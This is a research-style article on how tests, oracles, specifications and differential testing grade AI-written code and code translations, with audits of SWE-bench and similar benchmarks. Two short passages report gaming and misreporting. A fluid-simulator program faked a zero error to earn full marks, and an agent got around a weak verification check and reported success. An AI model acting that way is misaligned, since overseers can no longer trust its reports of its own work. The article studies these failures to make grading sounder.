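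A difference from the reference patch doesn't prove that an agent's patch is wrong, because the reference's developers also made choices that nobody asked for. Earlier researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to find such differences. According to Yao and colleagues, reviewers examined patches that differed from the reference and could confirm that the agent's patch was wrong in only 28.6% of cases.

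One example in TestJack's own results comes from a task in another benchmark, DeepSWE. The task asked for a flag showing whether a scrolling text box was "following" its newest entries, but the description didn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference set it to false, and all 30 patches under audit set it to true. Both readings made sense, but a generated test passed on the reference and failed on every patch.

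If the description only implies a requirement and more than half of the models skip it, Yao and colleagues blame the description and do not refute the patch. This rule needs patches from several models. Verified and Pro had patches from only one model, so the rule does little to protect the 7.6% and 29.2% figures from the effects of unclear descriptions.

The paper gives no independent error rate for the refutations, but it compares the full audit with a reduced version, which audits a few patches and runs the tests it finds on all the other patches for the same task. On three other benchmarks, the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of the reduced version's refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear descriptions, which suggests that the verdicts depend on how a model reads the task.

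TestJack can also miss wrong patches. If the reference fails to meet a requirement, it fails the new test too, and TestJack discards the test. The two percentages could therefore be too high or too low. Cases like Navidrome's missing column show that test suites do pass wrong patches, and Pro's tests probably miss more of them than Verified's, since Pro's rate is so much higher. But 29.2% is a share of all the passing patches, so it isn't a measured false-acceptance rate, which would be a share of all the wrong ones.

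### Correct patches that fail

A test can also require a detail that the task never mentions. One SWE-bench issue reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored its `copy` argument. The official test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

OpenAI hired developers to remove such tasks when it built SWE-bench Verified, but many remained. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, or 27.6%. These were the tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

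- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation. A task for pylint, a Python code checker, asks it to read type hints, but the test file imports a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. The developers of sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs together. The task describes one of the bugs and tests all three.
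- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 unaudited tasks.

Such tests can favor a model that remembers later versions of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from a later release in its written reasoning. An agent that had never seen the project's later history would probably have failed the tests even if its fix were equally good.

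OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had let through, so the true number could be higher.

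This audit covered both tests that reject correct code and tests that accept incorrect code. Tests that checked too little were the main fault in 4.1% of Pro's tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. These figures aren't directly comparable with TestJack's 29.2%, because OpenAI gave each task a main label, whereas TestJack looked for any requirement that a particular patch had broken. Tests that are mostly good can still accept a patch that misses one case.

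In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Hu tried to find overly demanding tests without expert review. They gave each task's description and tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked them to imagine competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Each model then had to decide whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only when both models answered no.

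Together the models flagged 100 of 112 tasks that earlier human reviews had found overspecified (89%), and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 that were known to be fine (4%). They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The accuracy figures come from clear cases, and all the known-fine tasks were from Verified, so the estimate for Pro is less certain. On Verified, the 30 best published agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

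### Why stricter tests can reject correct programs

Adding tests can only make a suite harder to pass. The new tests catch some incorrect code that the suite used to accept, but any test that requires more than the task does also rejects some correct code.

Suppose a tester has no contract and strengthens Suite B by running the original Python function on random integers and recording the results. One recorded test might check that `prev(-1, 5)` returns 3. The correct translation that tests for 0 returns -2 and fails, although -1 was never a valid position. The version `((i - 1) % n + n) % n` passes because it treats negative numbers as the original does. The grade again depends on resemblance to the original, now in behaviour instead of text.

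The same thing can happen on real benchmarks. SWE-ABS strengthens each task's tests before seeing any agent's patch, and takes its expected results from the reference patch. Aggarwal and Hu report that its tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed Verified's own tests. TestJack refuted 7.6% on the same benchmark. The two systems checked patches from different agents, so the gap between these figures doesn't show how many of SWE-ABS's rejections were mistakes. Yao and colleagues ran both systems on three other benchmarks, and TestJack's full audit agreed with only half of SWE-ABS's rejections.

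Loosening tests carries the opposite risk, that incorrect patches will pass. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the overspecified tests on Verified to accept other reasonable fixes. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the reference fix. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests for the fix but no others, 61% passed the loosened tests.

Some of those patches could be wrong, since a looser test can accept more wrong patches as well as more correct ones. Aggarwal and Hu therefore forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of the newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests had accepted wrong code. Even among the flagged tasks, one loosened pylint test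 accepts any absolute path containing the program's name. It passes a correct fix, but would also pass one that used `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue doesn't support.

If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks. That is an upper limit, but even a fraction of it could reorder the leaderboard, because the top agents' scores are close.

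### Repairing a test suite

The easiest repairs are the checks Crupi and colleagues ran. The reference solution must pass the tests, and an empty or dummy program must fail them. For a patch to existing code, the unrepaired version must also fail.

Added tests work best when somebody has written down which inputs are valid and can trace each expected result to a requirement. When a requirement is unclear, rewriting the description is safer than changing the test, because it removes the ambiguity without letting incorrect programs pass. In the scrolling example, one sentence defining the flag and one example with scrolling turned off would have been enough.

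Human review is slower, and it misses some bad tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers examined 1,699 tasks, with three people labelling each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. That rule was strict enough to discard good tasks, yet the 2026 audit still found dozens of bad ones among the 500 that OpenAI kept. The reviewers were experienced in Python but did not necessarily know the projects, so they may not have recognised every valid alternative fix.

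Writing new tasks and tests avoids relying on tests that developers wrote to confirm one particular fix, but the new tests can still be weak. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks with hand-written tests designed to accept any correct implementation, and TestJack refuted 43.5% of the patches that passed those tests.

Grading generated code can also reveal faults in the tests. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 faults in their own grading programs while building a benchmark. Of these, 24 made the programs reject correct work and 2 made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The imbalance may be partly because researchers are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass.

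Several faults became apparent when different models gave the same "wrong" answer. For example, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor that the task never defined. Such agreement doesn't prove the reference wrong, however. In another case, four programs agreed on a figure that differed from the reference, and the reference was right.

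The researchers also solved each numerical task by the method its description prescribed, to see whether that method could reach the required accuracy. The prescribed methods could not meet four of the tolerances.

The more serious false acceptance was in a task to build a fluid simulator. A 134-line program that simulated nothing received full marks. It copied formulas from the task description and reported its error as zero, and the grader accepted that figure. A grader can prevent this by calculating the error itself from the program's output.

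## Checking code when no test suite is supplied

A programmer who asks a model for a new function rarely has tests ready. Test inputs are easy to generate, but the programmer still lacks an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the outputs are correct. A grader can ask a model for the expected output, compare several programs, check a property that every correct output must have, or prove that the program meets a written specification.

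### Tests written by a model

The simplest approach is to give a model the task description, ask it for inputs and expected outputs, and run the program on them. The model gets some expected outputs wrong, however, and those tests reject correct programs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, reduced the damage by looking for agreement between many programs and many tests:

1. A model writes many programs for one task (100 per problem on HumanEval).
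2. The same model writes up to 500 tests from the task description, without seeing the programs.
3. The grader runs every program on every test.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
5. Each group's score is its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT returns a program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose a model writes ten C versions of `prev` and six tests. Five of the tests are right, two for position 0 and three for later positions. The sixth wrongly expects `prev(0, 5)` to be -1. Correct programs pass five of the six tests, and programs that return `(i - 1) % n` pass four.

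| Programs written | Score of correct group | Score of faulty group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 correct, 4 faulty | 6 × 5 = 30 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 3 correct, 7 faulty | 3 × 5 = 15 | 7 × 4 = 28 |

CodeT chooses correctly in the first row and wrongly in the second. It assumes that wrong programs rarely behave alike, so only correct ones form large groups. On HumanEval, it raised the pass@1 of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. With a weaker model, the samples for 53 of the 164 problems included a correct program that did not reach the top group. In one of these problems, the sorting direction depended on the sum of an array's first and last values, but the description was ambiguous, and programs that summed the whole array ranked highest.

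CodeT also ranks programs rather than passing or failing them, so if all the samples are wrong, it returns a wrong one. Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies the same agreement check to the tests and discards those that fail it.

### How often generated tests are wrong

In *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025), between 60% and 73% of generated tests were correct, averaged across models and benchmarks. At that rate, a grader cannot reasonably require a program to pass every test. If each of ten tests had an independent 70% chance of being correct, a correct program would have only about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of passing them all. The share of tests passed is more useful, since correct programs should still pass more tests than wrong ones on average.

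Most of these errors are in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for seven benchmarks and found that the expected output was wrong in about 80% or more of them. The rest had invalid inputs.

Newer models have the same difficulty on larger tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write whole test suites from a specification alone. The researchers ran each suite on a correct human-written implementation and on wrong implementations by the model that wrote the suite.

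| Model | Suites that passed the correct implementation | Suites that failed a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |

The last column is imprecise because it covers only 7 to 20 repositories per model. For GPT-5.6, the 95% interval is 23% to 78%. The models also faced different bugs, and a stronger model's own mistakes may be harder to catch. Even so, none of the four wrote suites that reliably accepted correct code.

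Coding agents often test their own work before they stop. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared those tests' results with the results of hidden tests on tasks that add features to a program in stages. When the agent's last test run passed, the code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, against 50.4% for all stages. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. A pass on an agent's own tests was therefore almost no evidence that the code was correct.

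### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

A wrong test does little harm if it fails every program, because it doesn't favour any of them. It does more harm when the program and the test contain the same mistake. If a model reads "previous index" as allowing -1 for the first item, it may write both a faulty `prev` and a test that expects -1. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, a term from earlier work on programs that fail on the same inputs.

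Showing a model the code makes it more likely to write tests that expect the code's mistakes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, working from either the buggy or the repaired version, then ran every test on both. One buggy method compared two pieces of text and returned false whenever they were stored as different types, even if the characters matched. Given this code, a model wrote a test that expected false in that case.

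Averaged over the models, 3.84% of the tests written from buggy code required the buggy behaviour, compared with 0.46% of those written from repaired code. Only 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code caught the bug, compared with 8.51% of those written from repaired code. Models that reasoned before answering wrote more tests that required the buggy behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues then had the model describe what the method was meant to do and write tests from that description alone. The share of tests that caught the bug rose to 4.50%, and the share that required the buggy behavior fell to 2.69%. Giving the model both the description and the code helped much less. A tester should therefore generate tests from the task description where there is one, and keep the program out of the prompt.

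Having a different model write the tests from the one that wrote the code may not help by itself. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied programs that models had repaired after a change to a software library. On average, tests let through 16.1% of wrong repairs when the same model wrote the repair and the tests, and 18.7% when different models did. Models that misread the library's release notes tended to write tests with the same misreading, but the test writer's ability seemed to matter more than whether it had also written the repair.

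### Disagreement between programs

If an input has only one correct output and two programs return different outputs for it, at least one of the programs is wrong. A grader can tell this without knowing the correct output.

Let A and B be two programs that a model writes for the same task, f the correct program, and x a randomly chosen valid input. When A(x) and B(x) differ, they cannot both equal f(x), so the probability of a disagreement is at most the sum of the two programs' probabilities of being wrong. A and B come from the same model and prompt, so those two probabilities are equal:

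```text
P(A(x) ≠ B(x)) ≤ P(A(x) ≠ f(x)) + P(B(x) ≠ f(x))
disagreement rate ≤ 2 × error rate
error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2
```

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) proved this bound in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* and called the disagreement rate incoherence. The bound holds even when programs share mistakes, but shared mistakes weaken it. Suppose a model sometimes writes the faulty C version of `prev` and otherwise writes a correct one, and the grader tries positions 0 to 4 in a five-item list equally often. The faulty version then fails on one input in five.

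| Share of faulty programs | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Lower bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.060 | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| 90% | 0.180 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |

The error rate triples from the first row to the second, but the disagreement rate falls by more than half. In the last row, every program makes the same mistake, so the grader doesn't detect it.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems. For each task, they generated ten programs and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmark's own. They measured incoherence by comparing the programs' outputs with each other, and error by comparing them with the reference solution's outputs.

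Programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where at least one program made an error. Errors were less common on tasks where no disagreement appeared, but they still occurred. The mean error rate on those tasks was 0.19 for MBPP, compared with 0.30 over all tasks, and 0.05 for HumanEval, compared with 0.11.

Incoherence was much better at ranking models. The researchers ranked the 16 models twice, by the share of tasks with any disagreement and by the share with any error. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace grading against a reference solution. That is plausible for ranking models on short Python functions, but these models ranged from the small Ministral 8B to Claude 4 Opus, and closely matched models would be harder to rank. A model's rank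 also doesn't measure how many of its programs are correct.

The settings have to be the same for every model. Temperature controls how varied a model's outputs are. Incoherence detected 54% of GPT-4o's faulty MBPP tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and 81% at a temperature of 1, so a model running at a low temperature would look better than it is. Generating 50 programs per task instead of 10 also raised detection on MBPP, from 72% to 81%, but increased the cost from about $9 to $44.

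The study reports no false positives, which follows from its assumption that each input has one correct output. Without that assumption, correct programs can disagree, as the two correct C translations of `prev` do at position -1. The grader therefore needs to restrict the inputs, as EvalPlus does with its contracts. A disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong.

Models' mistakes are often alike. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues recorded which tests each wrong program failed on problems from AtCoder, a programming-competition site. Most pairs of model-written programs had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same pattern of passes and failures, while human programs varied much more. Combining programs from several models produced a wider range of errors, so disagreement checks can catch more of them. This helps only partly, because *Reducing Hallucinations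 in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) notes that different models can share errors too.

### Comparing outputs that differ only in form

Disagreement checks need a way to decide whether two outputs are the same. Exact comparison works for `prev`, but not for commands in Bash, the usual command language on Linux. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report the disk usage of a folder, but the first prints a plain number and the second prints the size in units such as megabytes.

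In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) ran a model's command and a reference command in identical isolated environments. They then gave GPT-4 the request, both commands and their printed outputs, and asked whether the commands were equivalent. They tested this method on 300 equivalent pairs and 300 non-equivalent pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | Equivalent pairs recognised |
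|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads the commands only | 76% | 51% |
| Run both, compare outputs by word overlap | 82% | 65% |
| Run both, GPT-4 compares outputs | 95% | 91% |

Because the commands were run, GPT-4 didn't have to predict what they would do. The method wrongly accepted only about 1% of the non-equivalent pairs, but those pairs were easy because the researchers made them by matching each command with one for a different request. A model's wrong command usually attempts the right task and gets a detail wrong, so the 95% may overstate accuracy on real mistakes. The method also needs a reference command, and references can be bad. The researchers found errors in 102 of the 224 pairs of request and command in an earlier Bash benchmark.

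### Round-trip checks

A round-trip check needs no reference. A model describes the program in words, then writes a new program from the description without seeing the original. The grader runs both on the same inputs and flags any difference.

For the faulty C version of `prev`, the model might write "returns the previous index, wrapping to the end". A program written from this description would return 4 for `prev(0, 5)`, while the original would return -1, so the check would catch the bug because the description is wrong about the code. If the model had accurately written "returns the previous index, or -1 for the first of several items", the new program would have the same bug and pass. A correct program can also fail the check if the description leaves out a detail.

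A passing round trip is therefore evidence that the description matches the code, not that the code does what the user asked. A grader can also compare the description with the original request. The CodeSift system does this with a language model and never runs the code. Westenfelder and colleagues object that describing a Bash command accurately is as hard as writing one, so the grader may make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it grades.

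Checks on code are stronger when the program has a natural inverse. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write one program to convert raw test files into typed values and another to turn the values back into text. They accepted the pair only if every file came back identical. This catches lost data, because the second program cannot restore what the first one dropped. It can miss paired mistakes, such as when the first program swaps two fields and the second swaps them back.

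### Checking properties instead of expected outputs

A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input, even when the grader doesn't know the exact output. A property-based test generates many inputs, runs the program and checks the statement each time. For `prev`, one property is that the result must be a position in the list:

```text
0 <= prev(i, n) < n
```

The faulty C version breaks the rule that the result must be a valid position, because it returns -1 for `i = 0` and `n = 5`. Another reasonable property is that moving forward one place from the result leads back to `i`, so `(prev(i, n) + 1) % n` must equal `i`. The faulty version satisfies this property on every valid input, including the first item, where it returns -1 and adding 1 gives 0.

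| Expression returned | Result is a position | Forward step returns to `i` |
|---|---|---|
| `i == 0 ? n - 1 : i - 1` (correct) | holds | holds |
| `(i - 1) % n` (wrong) | breaks | holds |
| `i == 0 ? 4 : i - 1` (wrong) | breaks | breaks |
| `0` (wrong) | holds | breaks |

Together, the two properties allow only one output for each valid input, but neither is enough alone. To catch a bug, random testing still has to generate an input whose output violates one of them. Testing only five-item lists would miss the bug in the third program, as Suite B did.

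A metamorphic check compares the outputs of several related runs. For example, in a list of `n` items, making `n` calls to `prev`, each on the previous result, should return to the starting position. From position 3 in a five-item list, the faulty version gives 2, 1, 0, -1 and -2, so it fails. But a program that moves forward instead of back would pass, and so would one that returns `i` unchanged.

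Models can also write properties, but these can contain the same mistakes as the program, just as generated tests can. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* gives an example in which a model wrote a program and, independently, a condition for checking its output, and both contained the same error. A weak condition can also accept many wrong programs, so agreement between a program and a generated condition is not strong evidence that either is right.

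### What a proof guarantees

A formal specification states such properties precisely enough for a computer to reason about them. It has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs. With `r` as the returned value, a specification of `prev` could be:

```text
precondition:   n >= 1 and 0 <= i < n
postcondition:  0 <= r < n and (r + 1) % n == i
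```

The programmer or model supplies the program, the specification and, usually, hints for the proof, such as facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. A verifier turns these into logical formulas and tries to prove that every valid input leads to an acceptable output. For the correct C version, it can treat `i = 0` and larger positions as two cases, much as the proof in the first section did. A successful proof also covers valid inputs that no test would have tried.

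A failed proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The program may be wrong, or the verifier may need better hints or more time. A grader that rejects every program whose proof fails will reject some correct code.

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so the grader has to check the specification before trusting the proof. If the specification is too weak, for example because it omits `0 <= r < n`, a verifier can correctly prove that the faulty `(i - 1) % n` meets the remaining postcondition. A specification that is too strong rejects correct programs. For a translation, the source program can serve as the specification, which avoids part of this problem.

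### Grading the specification

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models can write specifications that match a task description. They used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-competition site, and Verus, a verifier for programs in the Rust language. Their evaluator compiles each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete inputs and outputs. It then runs four kinds of test:

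- valid inputs, which the precondition must accept;
- invalid inputs, which it must reject;
- correct outputs, which the postcondition must accept;
- wrong outputs, which it must reject.

A specification that accepts everything would pass tests that use only valid inputs and correct outputs, so the evaluator also tests invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of these come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 76.6% of problems when the evaluator tested only valid inputs and correct outputs, and on 57.8% when it also tested invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8%.

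In one problem, a program had to split a range of integers into pairs with no common divisor except 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required only that the numbers in each pair were not both even. The postcondition accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3, so a verifier could have certified a program that printed that pair.

Writing a program was often easier for GPT-5.3-Codex than specifying it. Among the problems for which it wrote a wrong specification, the model also attempted Python solutions to 187 that had a single correct output for each input. It solved 153 of them, or 82%.

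Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications by reading them, leaving out those that did not compile.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepted (336) | 310 | 26 |
| Evaluator rejected (191) | 49 | 142 |

The judge accepted 49 (26%) of the specifications that failed at least one test. It also rejected 8% of those that passed every test, though some of these rejections may be right, because a finite set of tests can miss errors. The acceptances are more clearly mistakes, because each of those specifications handled a specific input or output wrongly.

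### What AI-written proofs now cost

The labour of writing proofs was long the main obstacle to verification. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), earlier AI systems proved only about 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted, which were mostly about simple sequential programs.

Agents have since completed much larger proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Claude agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The work took 492 agent sessions and 235 million output tokens. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented cloud machines and the researchers' time.

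The cost of finding a proof varies widely even for a single program. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) gave four agent systems the same problem and the same underlying model. Three found a proof, at costs of $2.36, $8.67 and $10.74, while the fourth cost $5.48 and did not finish. The successful proofs were similar in size and structure, and most of the difference in cost came from sending the model a growing record of earlier work at each step.

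Failed attempts can account for most of the cost of building and verifying code. *Vero* (2026) had agents build and verify whole software repositories, and unfinished runs cost more than finished ones. The exact costs are uncertain because the researchers had to estimate them for 223 of the 344 runs. For a grader that needs thousands of verdicts, a few dollars per program is still far more than the cost of running tests.

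As proofs become cheaper, the specification remains a weak point. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote and verified security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proofs, and estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. Some defects survived verification. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a key-derivation routine with transposed values met every condition the verifier checked. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Running the finished program on a few inputs with known outputs takes little effort and can reveal such faults, because those examples do not depend on the specification being complete.

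## Grading a code translation against its source program

The source program shows what a translation should output. The Python version of `prev` returns 4 for the first position in a five-item list, so a C translation should too. Running the source program on any other valid input gives the expected output, so nobody has to write it or ask a model for it.

As *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) notes, a disagreement among several generated programs shows only that at least one has a bug. When a translation disagrees with its source program, the grader also knows that the bug is in the translation.

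A source program's behavior may not be what its developers intended. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) counted 160 defects in published translations. In 12 of them, the translation had fixed a bug in the C program or followed a recorded expected output that the C program didn't produce. A user might prefer those translations to exact ones.

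The source's behaviour can also depend on the compiler. *SEDCoT* (2026), a study of translation from COBOL, compiled the original programs with GnuCOBOL and treated GnuCOBOL's behaviour as correct. A translation that matched the behaviour of a different COBOL compiler could have lost marks.

### Differential testing step by step

EvalPlus used differential testing to compare programs written in the same language. Comparing a translation with its source takes more work at almost every step because the two programs are in different languages.

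The grader first needs inputs. It can start with the source project's own tests, then add extreme values, random values and slightly altered copies of earlier inputs. Generating inputs automatically in this way is called fuzzing. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input runs, and favours inputs that reach new parts.

In *Kaizen*, Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026) fuzzed scientific programs that models had translated from CUDA, a language for Nvidia's graphics processors, to OpenMP. One program simulates neurons, which cannot fire again for a short time after firing. The researchers had added two unused variables to the source to see if they would confuse the model. The model removed them, along with the next line, which counted down the time until a neuron could fire again. The translation still matched the original on three of the developers' test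 inputs, the largest with 500,000 neurons. A fuzzed input with 1,280 neurons and a single time step exposed the bug.

A language model can also direct the search for inputs on which the source program and its translation disagree. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025), an agent repeatedly rewrites the fuzzer to look for them.

Next, the grader has to give both programs the same value, although each language stores it differently. This is easy for integers and hard for objects whose contents a library hides, such as cryptographic keys. In *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model design a shared format and write converters between it and each language, Go and Rust, using only the libraries' public functions. They accepted the converters only if sample values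 were unchanged after being converted from Go to Rust and back.

The grader then runs both programs with a time limit and records crashes as well as results. Ludwig and colleagues counted any crash as an error. If a translation took much longer than the original, for example ten times as long, they recorded a timeout and left it out of the correctness analysis.

Finally, the grader compares the outputs. Comparing return values alone is not enough, because a program may also print text, write a file or change an array the caller passed to it. Hassnain compared return values, printed output, written files and exit codes (the numbers programs return to the operating system when they end). For libraries, Hassnain also compared the calls they made back to the program using them.

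If the translation and its source program produce different outputs, the grader has a specific input that anyone can rerun. Matching outputs are weaker evidence because, as *ForTress* (2026) points out, agreement on the tested inputs doesn't establish equivalence on the others.

The grader also has to turn many comparisons into one score. In *SEDCoT*, no translated program matched its source on all 500 generated inputs, so requiring a perfect record would have failed every translation. *SEDCoT* instead reported the average share of inputs that matched. Many of the inputs were truncated text filled with random or unprintable characters, which real users might never supply.

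### Choices that change the verdict

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A translation that splits a sum among several processors may add the numbers in a different order, and its output may then differ from the source program's in the last digit.

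*ForTress*, which translates Fortran into Python, sets the strictest standard by requiring every bit of the results to match. Hassnain accepted relative differences of up to one part in a million for some systems. Ludwig and colleagues used the tolerance built into each application.

For arrays, the grader also has to choose how to combine the differences. Suppose each of a million numbers is off by 10^-9. The largest difference is 10^-9 but the total is 10^-3, so with a tolerance of 10^-6 the array would pass if the grader used the largest difference and fail if it used the total. A loose tolerance can also hide a bug. In the neuron simulation, the faulty translation gave 0.001 where the original gave 0.000, and the application's tolerance was 0.001. That value would have passed if the tolerance had been ten times larger.

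Some C operations have no defined result, such as reading past the end of an array or overflowing a signed integer. The earlier reference for `prev`, `((i - 1) % n + n) % n`, overflows when `i` is 1,000,000,000 and `n` is 1,500,000,000.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| C | undefined |
| Same expression in Rust, debug build | stops with an error |
| Same expression in Rust, release build | -294,967,297 |

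The Rust results differ because debug builds check for overflow by default and release builds do not, as *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) explains. Neither result is a translation error, because the C standard allows any result for this input. But C defines unsigned integers to wrap round to 0 after their largest value, so a Rust translation that stops with an error there is wrong.

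To exclude undefined behaviour, Hassnain counted a difference only if the C program passed tools that detect such behaviour, under two compilers, and gave the same output at three optimisation levels and with its character type treated as either signed or unsigned. The choice of Rust build mattered little in these results, since 86 of the 88 crashes and integer errors that Hassnain reran also appeared in the other build.

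Other mismatches are real errors, even when the translation looks like a faithful copy. The rows of this table come, in order, from *RustAssure* (Rabbi and colleagues, 2025), *MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026), and Hassnain.

| Source | Translation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Python's `round` | C's `round` | 2.5 becomes 2 in Python and 3 in C |
| C's `switch` | Rust's `match` | C can continue from one case into the next, but Rust does not |
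| Go code that counts characters | Rust's `.len()`, which counts bytes | one emoji counts as 1 in Go and 4 in Rust |
| C's `scanf` | Rust's `parse` | C reads " 12" as a number, but Rust rejects the leading space |

Error handling often requires judgement. Ibrahimzada and colleagues counted a Rust translation as wrong because it returns an error when a word is missing from a list, whereas the original Go function skips the word. In another pair, a C function returns a copy of a folder's path, while the Rust version returns a read-only reference to the original. An automated grader marked these as different, but human reviewers overruled it because a developer wouldn't care about the difference.

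### Correct translations that fail

Mistakes in the grading setup can make a correct translation fail. Rabbi and colleagues studied 6,164 translations between C, C++, Java, Python and Go, and found about 600 initial failures from GPT-4o. They inspected 150 of these by hand and blamed the setup only if correcting it made the unchanged translation pass.

Some of the failures occurred because the standard compile command omitted the linker flags for libraries that handle mathematics, cryptography and very large numbers. Other translations ran out of time because the benchmark kept the source language's time limit. A Python translation of a fast C++ program can be too slow even if it uses the right algorithm.

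Badly converted tests were another cause. A model had converted EvalPlus's Python tests to Java and introduced errors in about 5% to 10% of the 164 cases. When the prompt specified the Java data types, the rate fell below 1%.

Rabbi and colleagues put the converted tests in a separate category because their frequency varies between models. The same category includes translations that contain the right function but never call it, so they print nothing. These translations are arguably real failures, since the source program prints an answer.

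The study shows that these faults occur, but not how often, because it doesn't give the share of the 150 failures that were false. Its three annotators also reviewed separate sets of failures, so their agreement can't be measured.

Fuzzers can also cause false failures. *RustAssure* reports that only 10 of 31 compiled translations passed the fuzzing stage of an earlier system, FLOURINE, because the fuzzer kept crashing. *RustAssure* uses symbolic execution, which runs programs with symbols in place of specific inputs, and found 25 of the same 31 translations equivalent to their sources.

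### Wrong translations that pass

Systems that translate C to Rust usually check their own output and report the share that passes. Hassnain surveyed 34 such systems that use language models. Only one of the papers reported testing its check on translations known to be wrong. Many systems repair a translation until it passes the check on certain inputs, but only six papers reported results on inputs that the repair process had not used.

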